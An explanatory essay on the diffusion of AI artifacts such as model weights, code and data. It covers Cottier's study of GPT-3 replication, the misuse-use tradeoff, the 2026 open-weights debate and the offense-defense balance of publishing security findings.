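# Which AI artifacts are worth diffusing, and how to diffuse them with least risk: the open questions

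## AI artifacts and how they spread

An AI artifact is a product of AI research or development, such as a trained model, the code that trained it, a dataset, an algorithm, or a test of what a model can do. Many artifacts eventually reach people other than their makers. AI governance researchers call this diffusion, meaning that an actor acquires an artifact someone else already has. (This is unrelated to the "diffusion models" that generate images.) An actor can acquire an artifact without copying the original file. For example, a company that trains its own model to do roughly what a rival's model does has, in this sense, acquired the rival's artifact.

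Much of this vocabulary comes from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts that Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. Cottier asked "which artifacts are best to diffuse, and how to diffuse them with minimum risk". He left both questions to later work, and they are still open.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

Most of the argument is about trained language models. A language model predicts the next piece of a text by doing arithmetic on a set of numbers called its weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, which is more than four times the memory of the best AI chip of 2022, but they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training them took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations.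 People in the field use the word "compute" for both this computation and the chips that perform it.

Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training. It changes the weights, unlike prompting, in which the user types instructions or examples.

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access through a programming interface (an API), which let customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training code. The two kinds of access differ in price as well as control. Rethink Priorities estimated that generating 150 million English words in 2022 cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API, compared with $240 in rented computing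 to run BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size. Even the largest deployment that Cottier considered financially worthwhile cost about a fifth as much as developing such a model. Releasing the weights therefore gave outsiders most of what they lacked, because they no longer had to pay for development.

### Routes from one actor to another

The simplest route is open publication, in which the makers release the artifact or agree to its release. A leak has the same result without their consent. In early 2023 Meta began taking requests from researchers for the weights of its LLaMA model, and a downloadable copy appeared on the message board 4chan one week later, on 3 March, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*.

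Theft means taking files from the owner's private servers by hacking or espionage, and extortion means getting them by threat. Cottier knew of no theft of a GPT-3-like model. Two security specialists at the AI company Anthropic could not recall a real theft of any model, one in conversation with Cottier and the other in an interview with Rob Wiblin that Cottier cites. This is weak evidence, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may never notice. How much theft contributes to diffusion will stay unknown until developers routinely disclose break-ins, and even then they can't disclose the thefts they fail to detect.

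Replication is slower and legal. Cottier counted a model as a replication only if a group trained it from scratch with the same architecture as the original and it scored within two percentage points of the original on the benchmarks used to test both. He admitted that the two-point threshold was somewhat arbitrary. He also treated a borderline case as replication, in which a group queries a hosted model, collects its answers and trains a new model on them. This is a form of what is now usually called distillation.

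Incremental research is a looser form of diffusion, in which a group makes a fairly small change to a published method and ends up with something comparable or better. Cottier counted this as diffusion, even though nobody has copied anything, on the grounds that a group able to improve on a result could probably have reproduced it, and that researchers prefer to improve because novelty gets attention and publication.

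AI artifacts also spread through multiple discovery, in which two groups independently reach the same result, usually from the same earlier work. This limits what secrecy can achieve. If a second laboratory is three months away from a finding, keeping the finding secret delays its spread by about three months. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers another group would have needed six months either to develop a model with GPT-3's abilities or to discover the regularities behind it, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

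The evidence is mixed on whether the GPT-3 paper sped up work at Google and DeepMind. DeepMind, then a separate laboratory from Google's own AI teams, was already scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared. But Geoffrey Irving, who worked on that effort, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", and no one else announced a comparable model for a full year. Cottier also extrapolated earlier trends in training compute and concluded that GPT-3 had arrived about eleven months earlier than expected. None of this shows what Google and DeepMind would have done without the paper. Their internal plans from before May 2020 would be much better evidence.

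### What happened after GPT-3

The study covered nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier started with an existing database of AI systems and kept the language models that took more than 10²³ operations to train. He removed those that use only part of their network for each input, then added candidates that experts mentioned and others from a list of recent Chinese models. He chose among these based on their similarity to GPT-3, whether their developers had set out to replicate it, and how much it seemed to have influenced those developers. Two of the nine were clearly weaker than GPT-3, but he kept them because they looked like failed attempts to match it. The study took roughly 500 hours and drew on conversations or correspondence with about 30 experts. Many of its figures are one person's estimates, some with ranges that span a factor of ten.

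DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release, though it published nothing about Gopher for another year. Outsiders waited much longer for weights. Meta released OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3, in May 2022, about two years after the original, and researchers had to apply for the weights. BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July.

The two-year figure depends on counting OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. OPT-175B scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across fourteen shared benchmarks, just inside Cottier's threshold, but practitioners who used both found OPT much worse. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT was very likely the significantly weaker model overall, and that with hindsight he would probably not have called it a successful replication. Two years is therefore the wait for the most faithful open attempt,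 and the wait was longer on a stricter test.

#### Why it took so long

Compute was the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of skilled engineers. Rethink Priorities estimated that the average project spent sixteen times as much on compute as on salaries, though salaries don't fully reflect how hard it was to find the right engineers. GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI perhaps $12 million, while OPT-175B's cost Meta about $1.7 million, mainly because a new generation of chips came out between the two runs. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimates rise to $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B.

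Skill and money can partly replace each other, and Cottier wrote down a simple formula for the trade. The total compute budget is

B = K × Q × p × r / U

where Q is the number of operations in the final run, p the list price of renting one operation on a chip working at full speed, r the fraction of that price the group really pays, U the share of the chips' top speed it manages to use, and K a multiplier for everything besides the final run. For a model of GPT-3's size on 2022 chips, Q × p comes to about $0.8 million. An elite laboratory might own its chips (r = 0.3), use half their speed (U = 0.5) and spend only as much on preparation as on the final run (K = 2). Its bill is about $1 million. A less experienced group that rents at a modest discount (r = 0.63), reaches 30% of top speed and needs five times the final run's compute in total pays about $8.6 million for the same model. Cottier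 thought four people with two years of relevant experience between them could manage it on $10 million, a sum that such a team would hardly have outside a large company. The formula leaves out a good deal, including the time a project takes and the trouble of assembling the team.

Published ideas can lower the bill too. In March 2022 DeepMind researchers published a formula for a language model's prediction error, given its number of weights N and the number of pieces of text D in its training:

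error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

GPT-3's figures, 175 billion weights and 300 billion pieces of text, give an error of about 2.00. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text. Cottier found that the combination reaching the same error with the least compute was about 15 billion weights and 1.2 trillion pieces of text. This takes a third of GPT-3's compute and produces a model less than a tenth of the size. Equal error does not guarantee equal performance on particular tasks. Still, this calculation cut the price of a GPT-3 equivalent by about two thirds without anyone releasing a model.

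#### What sped it up

Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up diffusion. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020 with little fanfare, and searches for the model stayed near zero until mid-July, when early users of the hosted version began posting examples of it writing working software. Cottier guessed that GPT-3 brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, again with a range of one to eighteen, but he could not separate the effect of the publicity from the effects of the paper or inside knowledge. A former Google engineer told him that the result was impressive engineering but not surprising.

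Sponsorship was second. The cloud company CoreWeave gave free computing to EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that wanted to replicate GPT-3 but produced only a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. French state agencies gave about €3 million worth of computing for BLOOM. Free software for training very large models was third, above all Megatron-LM, from the chip maker Nvidia. Meta, EleutherAI, the BLOOM team and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs all used Megatron-LM.

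Software of this kind is also the main component of what Cottier called a diffusion cascade. One developer keeps a model closed while other groups, each for its own reasons, publish things that help reproduce it: a training tool, a paper on splitting the work across thousands of chips, a smaller model of the same design, a cleaned-up dataset. None of these is equivalent to the closed model, but together they supply knowledge and resources that a replicator lacks. For example, EleutherAI built the Pile, a public text dataset, for its own models, and Meta then used part of it to train OPT-175B. A developer can't stop this process by protecting only its own model's weights.

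How much did each piece matter? In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier compared what the developers had released. Details of method and design were almost always public. Five of the nine models came without training code, and only EleutherAI released its full dataset. He then estimated what the releases and omissions had meant for the groups that followed:

- GPT-3's published training settings saved a replicator about 8% of the total compute cost (range 1–20%), because finding good settings takes many trial runs.
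- The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta, with more and better-paid engineers, by two weeks.
- The lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks.

These estimates are rough guesses. The estimate of how much time EleutherAI saved by copying GPT-3's settings is two weeks in the detailed post but one month in the summary of the series. The numbers are less believable than the ordering, in which small groups gained most from code and data, while the leading laboratories, which already had their own, gained mainly from learning that scale worked.

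Cottier also predicted, with 70% confidence, that the top three developers would publish less from then on, and he expected other developers to respond by continuing to release capable models for at least five years. Both predictions have held up so far. As of late 2026, the leading laboratories do not release the weights of their strongest models, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind. The stakes have also grown, because current models can finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which GPT-3 could not do.

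### The questions Cottier left

Cottier closed the series with a list of research questions, many with a note of how much full-time work he thought they deserved.

| Question | Suggested effort |
|---|---|
| Would the producers of large datasets agree to limit access to them? | At least 1 week |
| Could outsiders train on a dataset without receiving a copy, and would they accept that? | At least 2 days for each half |
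| How carefully do top developers weigh the dangers of what they publish, and how good is their security? | At least 3 days each |
| How important are leaks, theft, espionage and extortion? | About 1 month each |
| Did other systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero and the image generator DALL-E, spread in the same way? | 1 week each |
| How long do major AI results usually take to reach an open release? | 1 month |
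| How will young AI companies change their publication habits as they grow? | At least 1 week |
| What would it take to deploy an AI system that transforms society, and who could afford it? | 1 month |
| Could better algorithms cut training costs faster than spending on compute rises? | At least 1 month |
| Which technical measures could prevent or detect the leak of a model? | 1 week |

The first three rows follow up on his own proposals for limiting access to datasets and algorithmic insights. Most of the others are questions about how diffusion works, and someone with patience and the right contacts could make progress on them.

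The questions about value come near the end of the list, with no suggested amount of effort or method for answering them. They cover what the biggest benefits and harms of diffusion are, how likely each is, and how to increase the benefits and reduce the harms. Cottier's best guess was that diffusion did more harm than good under the publication habits of 2022, because more people work on making AI capable than on scrutinising it or making it safe. He thought careful diffusion of the right artifacts could reverse the balance, and gave the example of tools that make it easier to deploy models responsibly. He did not claim to have argued the point thoroughly.

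## When spreading an artifact does more good than harm

Cottier used the term "differential diffusion" for spreading the artifacts that do net good while limiting those that do net harm. This works as a policy only if artifacts differ in their net effect, someone can tell the good ones from the bad ones before release, and the good ones can spread without the bad ones spreading too. People who disagree about releasing AI models usually doubt at least one of these claims, often without saying which.

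### An older idea about technology

The broader idea is differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that make the world safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, according to Nielsen (2024), and later applied it to AI in the book *Superintelligence*. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a principle for research funders and regulators, who can influence which technology arrives first. One of its examples is low-emission energy, which governments have already favoured over the riskier technology it replaces.

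Sandberg, a member of the same team, explains in the chapter *Differential Technology Development* why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Bostrom had conjectured that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can provide. If so, nobody can prevent a dangerous technology forever, but people may still be able to change which other technologies exist when it arrives. Sandberg suggests that the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if vaccines had come before long sea voyages.

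Applying this to diffusion changes the problem, because funders of development choose among things that don't exist yet, while diffusion starts with something somebody already has. People can examine it before spreading it, but copying a file is also far easier than inventing a vaccine. Sandberg's earliest example is as much about diffusion as invention. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period, tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and they spread knowledge of defensive warfare to the cities under attack.

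Some protections can't be built until the artifact they guard against is available. For example, engineers may need a capable model to build a tool that detects attacks by such models. Holding back the model then holds back the tool too, so an artifact that looks harmful by itself may be worth spreading for what people can build from it.

### Who gains and who loses

The table lists the main effects people attribute to wider diffusion. The first five are claimed benefits and the last three are claimed harms.

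| Effect | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny of the artifact | Users, independent researchers | The developer, if the faults are embarrassing |
| Safety research by more people | Academics and small laboratories without a leading model of their own | Potential victims, if a finding also helps attackers |
| Defence | Security teams, people who maintain software | Attackers, unless they gain more from the same artifact |
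| Local control | Hospitals, companies and governments that want to keep their data | Hosting companies, which lose customers and oversight |
| Less concentrated power | Smaller developers, customers, countries without a leading laboratory | The leading laboratories |
| Misuse | Criminals, hostile states | Their victims |
| More actors able to cause an accident | Hardly anyone | Bystanders, and careful developers who share the blame |
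| Faster racing | Groups that are catching up | The leader, and everyone else if laboratories cut safety work |

Some of these effects are both benefits and harms. Local control lets a hospital adapt a model without sending patient records to anyone, but it also lets a powerful user escape the developer's rules. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on isolated classified networks without having to negotiate a usage policy. The government benefits from this at the expense of anyone a usage policy would have protected.

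Faster progress can also count for or against spreading an artifact. The July 2026 blog post *Public Intelligence* counts it as a benefit of open code and data. Its example is image recognition, where high-quality models went in less than a year from something only Google could train to something a person could build on a desktop computer. Cottier counted the same process as a danger, because shared knowledge also helps the leading developer and because close rivals are less willing to accept delays for safety. He also saw an opposing effect, since a group that only wants to use a model has less reason to build its own once it can get one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Internal records showing whether laboratories shortened their safety testing after a rival's open release would be good evidence.

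### One artifact, two uses

Whether an artifact does more good than harm may depend on who uses it. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and reversed the penalty by swapping a 1 and a 0. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses the case to show how little may separate a medical tool from a weapons tool. The two uses share nearly all their code, so the program's net effect depends on who has it and what they want from it.

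A few artifacts are easier to judge than others. Anderljung and Hazell mention DeepNude, an application that removes the clothes from pictures of people, and models built to strip identifying watermarks from AI-generated images. It's hard to think of good uses for either that would outweigh the bad ones. Cottier's tools for responsible deployment are the opposite case, where the good uses outweigh the bad. Most of the argument concerns general-purpose models, which fall between these two cases.

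A developer can also change the artifact. Removing sexual images from the training data makes an image generator worse at producing them but leaves it nearly as good at landscapes. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the US government to pay for this approach on a large scale, by rewarding developers whose open-weight models meet standards of both performance and safety. Hedlin expects American researchers to find ways to remove dangerous biological and hacking abilities, and to add safeguards that users can't easily strip out. If they do, the choice between releasing and withholding a model becomes much less stark. The test would be whether skilled attackers can restore the missing abilities, and how much effort that takes.

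Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in the *Wisconsin Law Review* that openness is neither good nor evil in itself, and that the law should address it component by component. On this view, whether to release a model is too coarse a question, because the answer may differ for the weights, training data and code.

### Weighing misuse against lost use

Almost any restriction that stops bad uses also stops some good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total value of the good uses:

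Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio measures how well the restriction hits the misuses and spares the rest:

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of good uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

The paper's prose inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the equation is the version that makes sense. Multiplying the two gives the harm prevented divided by the good use lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

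As an invented example, suppose a model has a million good uses worth $10 each and a thousand misuses that do $2,000 of harm each. The Value Ratio is 0.2, so the model does five times as much good as harm. A filter catches 60% of the misuses and wrongly blocks 2% of the good uses. Half the harm from the blocked misuses happens anyway, because some people find another tool, while a blocked good use loses all its value. The filter therefore prevents $600,000 of harm and loses $200,000 of good use, a ratio of 3, so it is worth having.

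Now suppose the developer withholds the model from everyone. If good and bad users are equally able to find a substitute, the Targetedness Ratio is 1. The result drops to 0.2, meaning that withholding does five times as much harm as good. Withholding an artifact from everyone is therefore justified only if the artifact does more harm than good, or if the people who would misuse it have fewer alternatives than everyone else.

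The result can also depend on the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose there is a small chance that somebody uses the model to cause $10 billion of damage. If that chance is one in 100,000, the expected harm rises only from $2 million to $2.1 million. If it is one in 100, the expected harm is $102 million, about ten times the value of all the good uses. Above about one in 1,250, releasing the model does more harm than good. Providers' records of attempted misuse could supply most of the other numbers in the formula, but they are little help in estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

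Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act later, by limiting the harm or punishing whoever caused it, because people know more about what happened by then. They would restrict access to a capability when later measures don't work well enough, the possible harm is large and a well-targeted restriction is available. Toxin design meets these conditions. Society can't easily defend itself against a new chemical weapon, and a hosted drug-discovery model could refuse to output highly toxic compounds while letting approved researchers apply for exceptions. Fraudulent emails tailored to one person are harder to restrict this way because they look much like marketing emails, so a text filter would interfere with ordinary business. For this kind of misuse, Anderljung and Hazell favour hosted access that lets the provider investigate suspicious patterns across many requests.

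### Judging before release

All of this assumes somebody can estimate the harms in advance. The social scientist David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people don't know what a technology will do while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time they find out, it has become hard to change. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but they don't expect the tests to catch everything, especially in general-purpose models.

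In one of their examples, a Harvard student used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme in 2019. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they came from. Partly in response, the US government's comment website added tests to check that commenters are human. Learning from misuse after the fact worked here because the damage was small and the fix was easy, but it would be a terrible way to learn that a model can help someone make a pandemic virus.

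Foresight therefore matters most where trial and error does the most harm, and current practice there is uneven. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences between developers' safety practices, and no common standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a more commercial arrangement. Laboratories would get legal protection for cooperating on security, and in return would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

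Both proposals depend on how well the evaluations predict harm. We can test this by publishing specific predictions of harm before each release and checking them against what happened a year or two later. If the predictions were no more accurate than guesses based on the model's general ability, sorting artifacts one by one would be of little use.

### Steering the spread

Even if we judge correctly that an artifact should not spread, we may not be able to stop it. Sandberg reviewed past attempts to ban or restrict technologies and found that none of the bans was fully effective. They tended to work when the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people wanted it, or when there was a single point of decision. Nuclear weapons partly fit this pattern, since the general secrets got out but materials and key components stayed hard to obtain. Bans tended to fail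 when people could develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they badly wanted it, and when many parties were involved. The US tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code is too easy to share.

AI has features of both cases. Training a leading model takes a large number of chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished weights are an easily copied file that many people want. Policies that restrict chips are therefore more likely to work than policies that try to control copies of a released model. Sandberg also found that bans affect open research and commerce more than the technology itself, since researchers and companies mostly try to obey the law and criminals don't. A restriction could easily stop a university from using a model while a criminal group kept using it.

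Also, no single actor decides whether an artifact spreads. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, describes how the US government increasingly treats AI as a security asset to keep from its enemies, while the Chinese government promotes open-source AI to spread Chinese technology abroad. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls the capability, or only controls who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

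Whether spreading an artifact does more good than harm probably depends on the artifact and the length of time. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap is typical, withholding a model's weights delays the spread of its abilities by months. That delay may be long enough if defenders use it to repair software, and nearly worthless if nobody acts. Sandbrink and colleagues were fairly hopeful about this, and found that changing the order in which technologies arrive can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful one.

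### The argument of July 2026

These doubts became public in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*.

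The signatories argue that openness can make AI safer. They say closed models aren't safe by default, because people can break into them or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders never see. If a whole economy relies on a few such models, each one is a single point of failure. Open weights let many independent teams look for faults and develop safeguards, and they give defenders models comparable to the ones attackers use. The signatories also expect lower prices, more competition and customers who aren't tied to one supplier. They admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

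They mainly reject the need to sort open-weight models into those worth releasing and those too dangerous to release. They name no capability that would make a model too dangerous, and they want protections that answer "real and demonstrated harms", which leaves less room for judging models beforehand. Their main analogy is open-source software, where public inspection has often improved security. The analogy is weaker for misuse, because users install a corrected version of a program to protect themselves, while a criminal with a dangerous model has good reason to keep the old version.

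Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He denied that his company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks testing can reveal which artifacts are dangerous, and he would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology.

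Amodei has his own doubts about steering. A ban on American companies using Chinese models would miss the bad actors he worries about, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression, and that government might never release the model. So he wants to restrict chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation, which would affect how models are made more than how they are released. He also concedes that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and would need China's agreement. That is a demanding condition, though he thinks a shared interest in preventing biological attacks makes some cooperation possible.

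The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mostly to governments deciding which models to restrict. It agrees that neither open nor closed models are inherently better, but thinks government restrictions currently threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. It argues that a government that favours closed models makes it easier for itself or a later government to interfere with people's access to information, and that open models are a check on this. Someone could accept that some artifacts are harmful, and even that experts can identify them, and still think the power to restrict them will do more damage. Cato gives no estimate of either danger, so its position is a judgment about how governments behave. Evidence on whether past restrictions stayed within their original purpose would help to assess it.

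The Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that everyone in this debate has money at stake, because Nvidia gains when many small builders need chips and Anthropic's preferred remedies favour companies that already have chips.

### Power and public goods

The argument for openness as a limit on power doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) grants that many leaders of the top laboratories are thoughtful people in a difficult position, but writes that good intentions "are not a governance system." An institution that controls access to the best technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor and assume that it should decide who else gets access.

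Whittaker argues in *Reframing Impact* (2026) that open models are useful to examine and adapt, but that releasing weights does not undo the concentration of power in AI. Building AI still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and the large companies still control distribution. For example, anyone may download Kimi K3, but running its most capable version takes a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026).

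The same problem makes "public good" an imprecise term. Economists call something a pure public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published weights come close, since another download takes nothing from anybody. But they are useless without computing power and electricity, which cost money, so *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) classes AI models as impure public goods. It compares them to a lighthouse paid for by charges on ships.

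In development policy, the term has a stricter meaning. The Digital Public Goods Alliance certifies open software, data and content that serve the UN's development goals and meet safeguards such as doing no harm. It had not certified any AI systems by the time Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the question for the United Nations University in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. In the report's forewords, the university's rector stresses that an open licence doesn't make a system accessible to those who need it most, and officials of the Asian Development Bank warn that requiring fully open data and weights could invite misuse. Amodei similarly applies "public good" only to models without dangerous capabilities.

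In Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation, describes "public AI" as open-source systems that people can use freely and build for their own local needs, with public accountability for which capabilities get built. This is a broader and more expensive aim than publishing a model's weights.

Open weights seem to spread power by weakening a leading laboratory's hold over its customers. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can host a released model, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Open weights do much less to change who can train the next model. Researchers could test whether they spread that ability too by comparing who trains capable models, and on whose chips, before and after major open releases.

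Such figures would settle only part of the disagreement. In Anderljung and Hazell's formula, a more even spread of power counts as a benefit of good use, and somebody has to decide how much it is worth compared with, say, a small increase in the risk of a biological attack. Two people could agree on every capability test and every probability and still value that benefit differently. Both would release a model whose misuse would be mild, so their difference matters most for the strongest models, where the possible misuse and the power from exclusive control are greatest.

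## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Amodei and the signatories of the July 2026 letter disagreed about whether broad access to a model helps defenders more than attackers. The same question concerns any finding with a harmful use. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies to knowledge a term that scholars of international relations use for weapons. The offence-defence balance of a piece of knowledge is how much it helps attackers relative to defenders in an existing conflict. Knowledge is offence-biased if publishing it adds more to the harm from misuse than to the protection against it.

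This definition covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and other reasons to publish, so a finding can be offence-biased and still worth publishing.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Publication does little harm if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by working it out themselves or hearing it from other attackers. It also does little good if defenders already have the knowledge. For example, Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may well discover a new way to abuse its platform before an attacker does.

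Researchers often argue that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. Without some rule like that, every group could justify publishing by saying that others will. Estimates of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what available substitutes already make possible, do take into account what others will publish, so the two approaches can give opposite answers about the same paper.

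Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A paper's central insight helps skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves, code helps weaker groups that couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train the model. Publishing defensive knowledge can help attackers too, since they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

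Publication can give defenders ideas for a fix or tell them they have a problem. Neither helps much unless a fix is possible and people will work on it. The fix then has to reach everyone at risk, which is easy if one company can change its website and hard if millions of people must each replace a piece of hardware.

Shevlane and Dafoe give no weights or units for these factors, so when some favor attackers and others favor defenders, someone has to judge how large each effect is.

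### Why software researchers disclose after a delay

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. This is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, or responsible disclosure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual delay as 90 days, sometimes with another 30. The delay allows time to write a patch, and the deadline encourages the maker to finish it quickly. The paper also describes an economic model by Arora and colleagues in which the best deadline falls between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

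Software suits this arrangement unusually well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret doesn't protect users for long.

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for the delay to work:

- Attackers don't already know about the flaw.
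- The maker can patch it before anyone else finds it.
- Users install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw.

The last condition matters because a patch shows where the program was weak. Together, the conditions describe flaws that attackers will probably find eventually, but not in the next three months.

The evidence is mixed even for software. Landolt and colleagues cite a study by Rescorla that found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better. They also cite a model by Canann in which disclosure helps only if attackers would attack even without disclosure and enough users still install patches.

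AI researchers borrowed these ideas in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Critics also drew on software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated the model, objected that delays in that field were often only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several. Both sides assumed that something like a patch would exist by the end of the delay, but no patch can stop readers from believing fake news articles.

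### What AI has changed so far

AI weakens all three conditions. As Landolt and colleagues describe, AI agents let many people find the same flaw independently and cheaply, and the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. If attackers need hours and users take weeks to install an update, publishing the patch is enough to put users at risk until they install it.

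Defenders have gained as well. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 200 organisations AI help in finding flaws and uncovered more than 10,000 serious ones within weeks, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. On the attacking side, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network break-in from start to finish.

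These results show that both sides can do more, but not which side gained more. A flaw that defenders find remains dangerous until they fix it and users install the fix. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. They expected attacks to become more frequent and more complex, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. This is a forecast by companies that sell AI and security products. A better measure would be the share of serious flaws in a fixed set of programs that attackers exploit before most users have the patch. If that share fell after a major model release, it would suggest that defenders had gained more from the release.

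Even a good measurement might not stay accurate for long. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), argued that the balance can reverse as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and software attacks, growing investment helps attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed is

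1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

If p is 1%, this comes to about 9%, because the attacker rarely finds anything. It rises to 94% when p is 50%, then falls back to 9% when p is 99%, because the defender has repaired nearly everything. When p is 99.9%, it is about 1%. Publishing a better tool for finding flaws could therefore do harm while such tools are mediocre but do good once they are excellent.

The reversal depends on whether the program has a limited number of flaws and whether they are repaired quickly. New code keeps adding flaws, and repairs take time. Landolt and colleagues, whose model includes the slow work of testing and distributing patches, found that equal access to better AI doesn't help the defender and can make the defender worse off. Data on how many flaws remain in a program after repeated AI searches would show whether real software is near the point where defenders start to win.

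### Locks, viruses and voices

Some flaws are easy to describe but expensive to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

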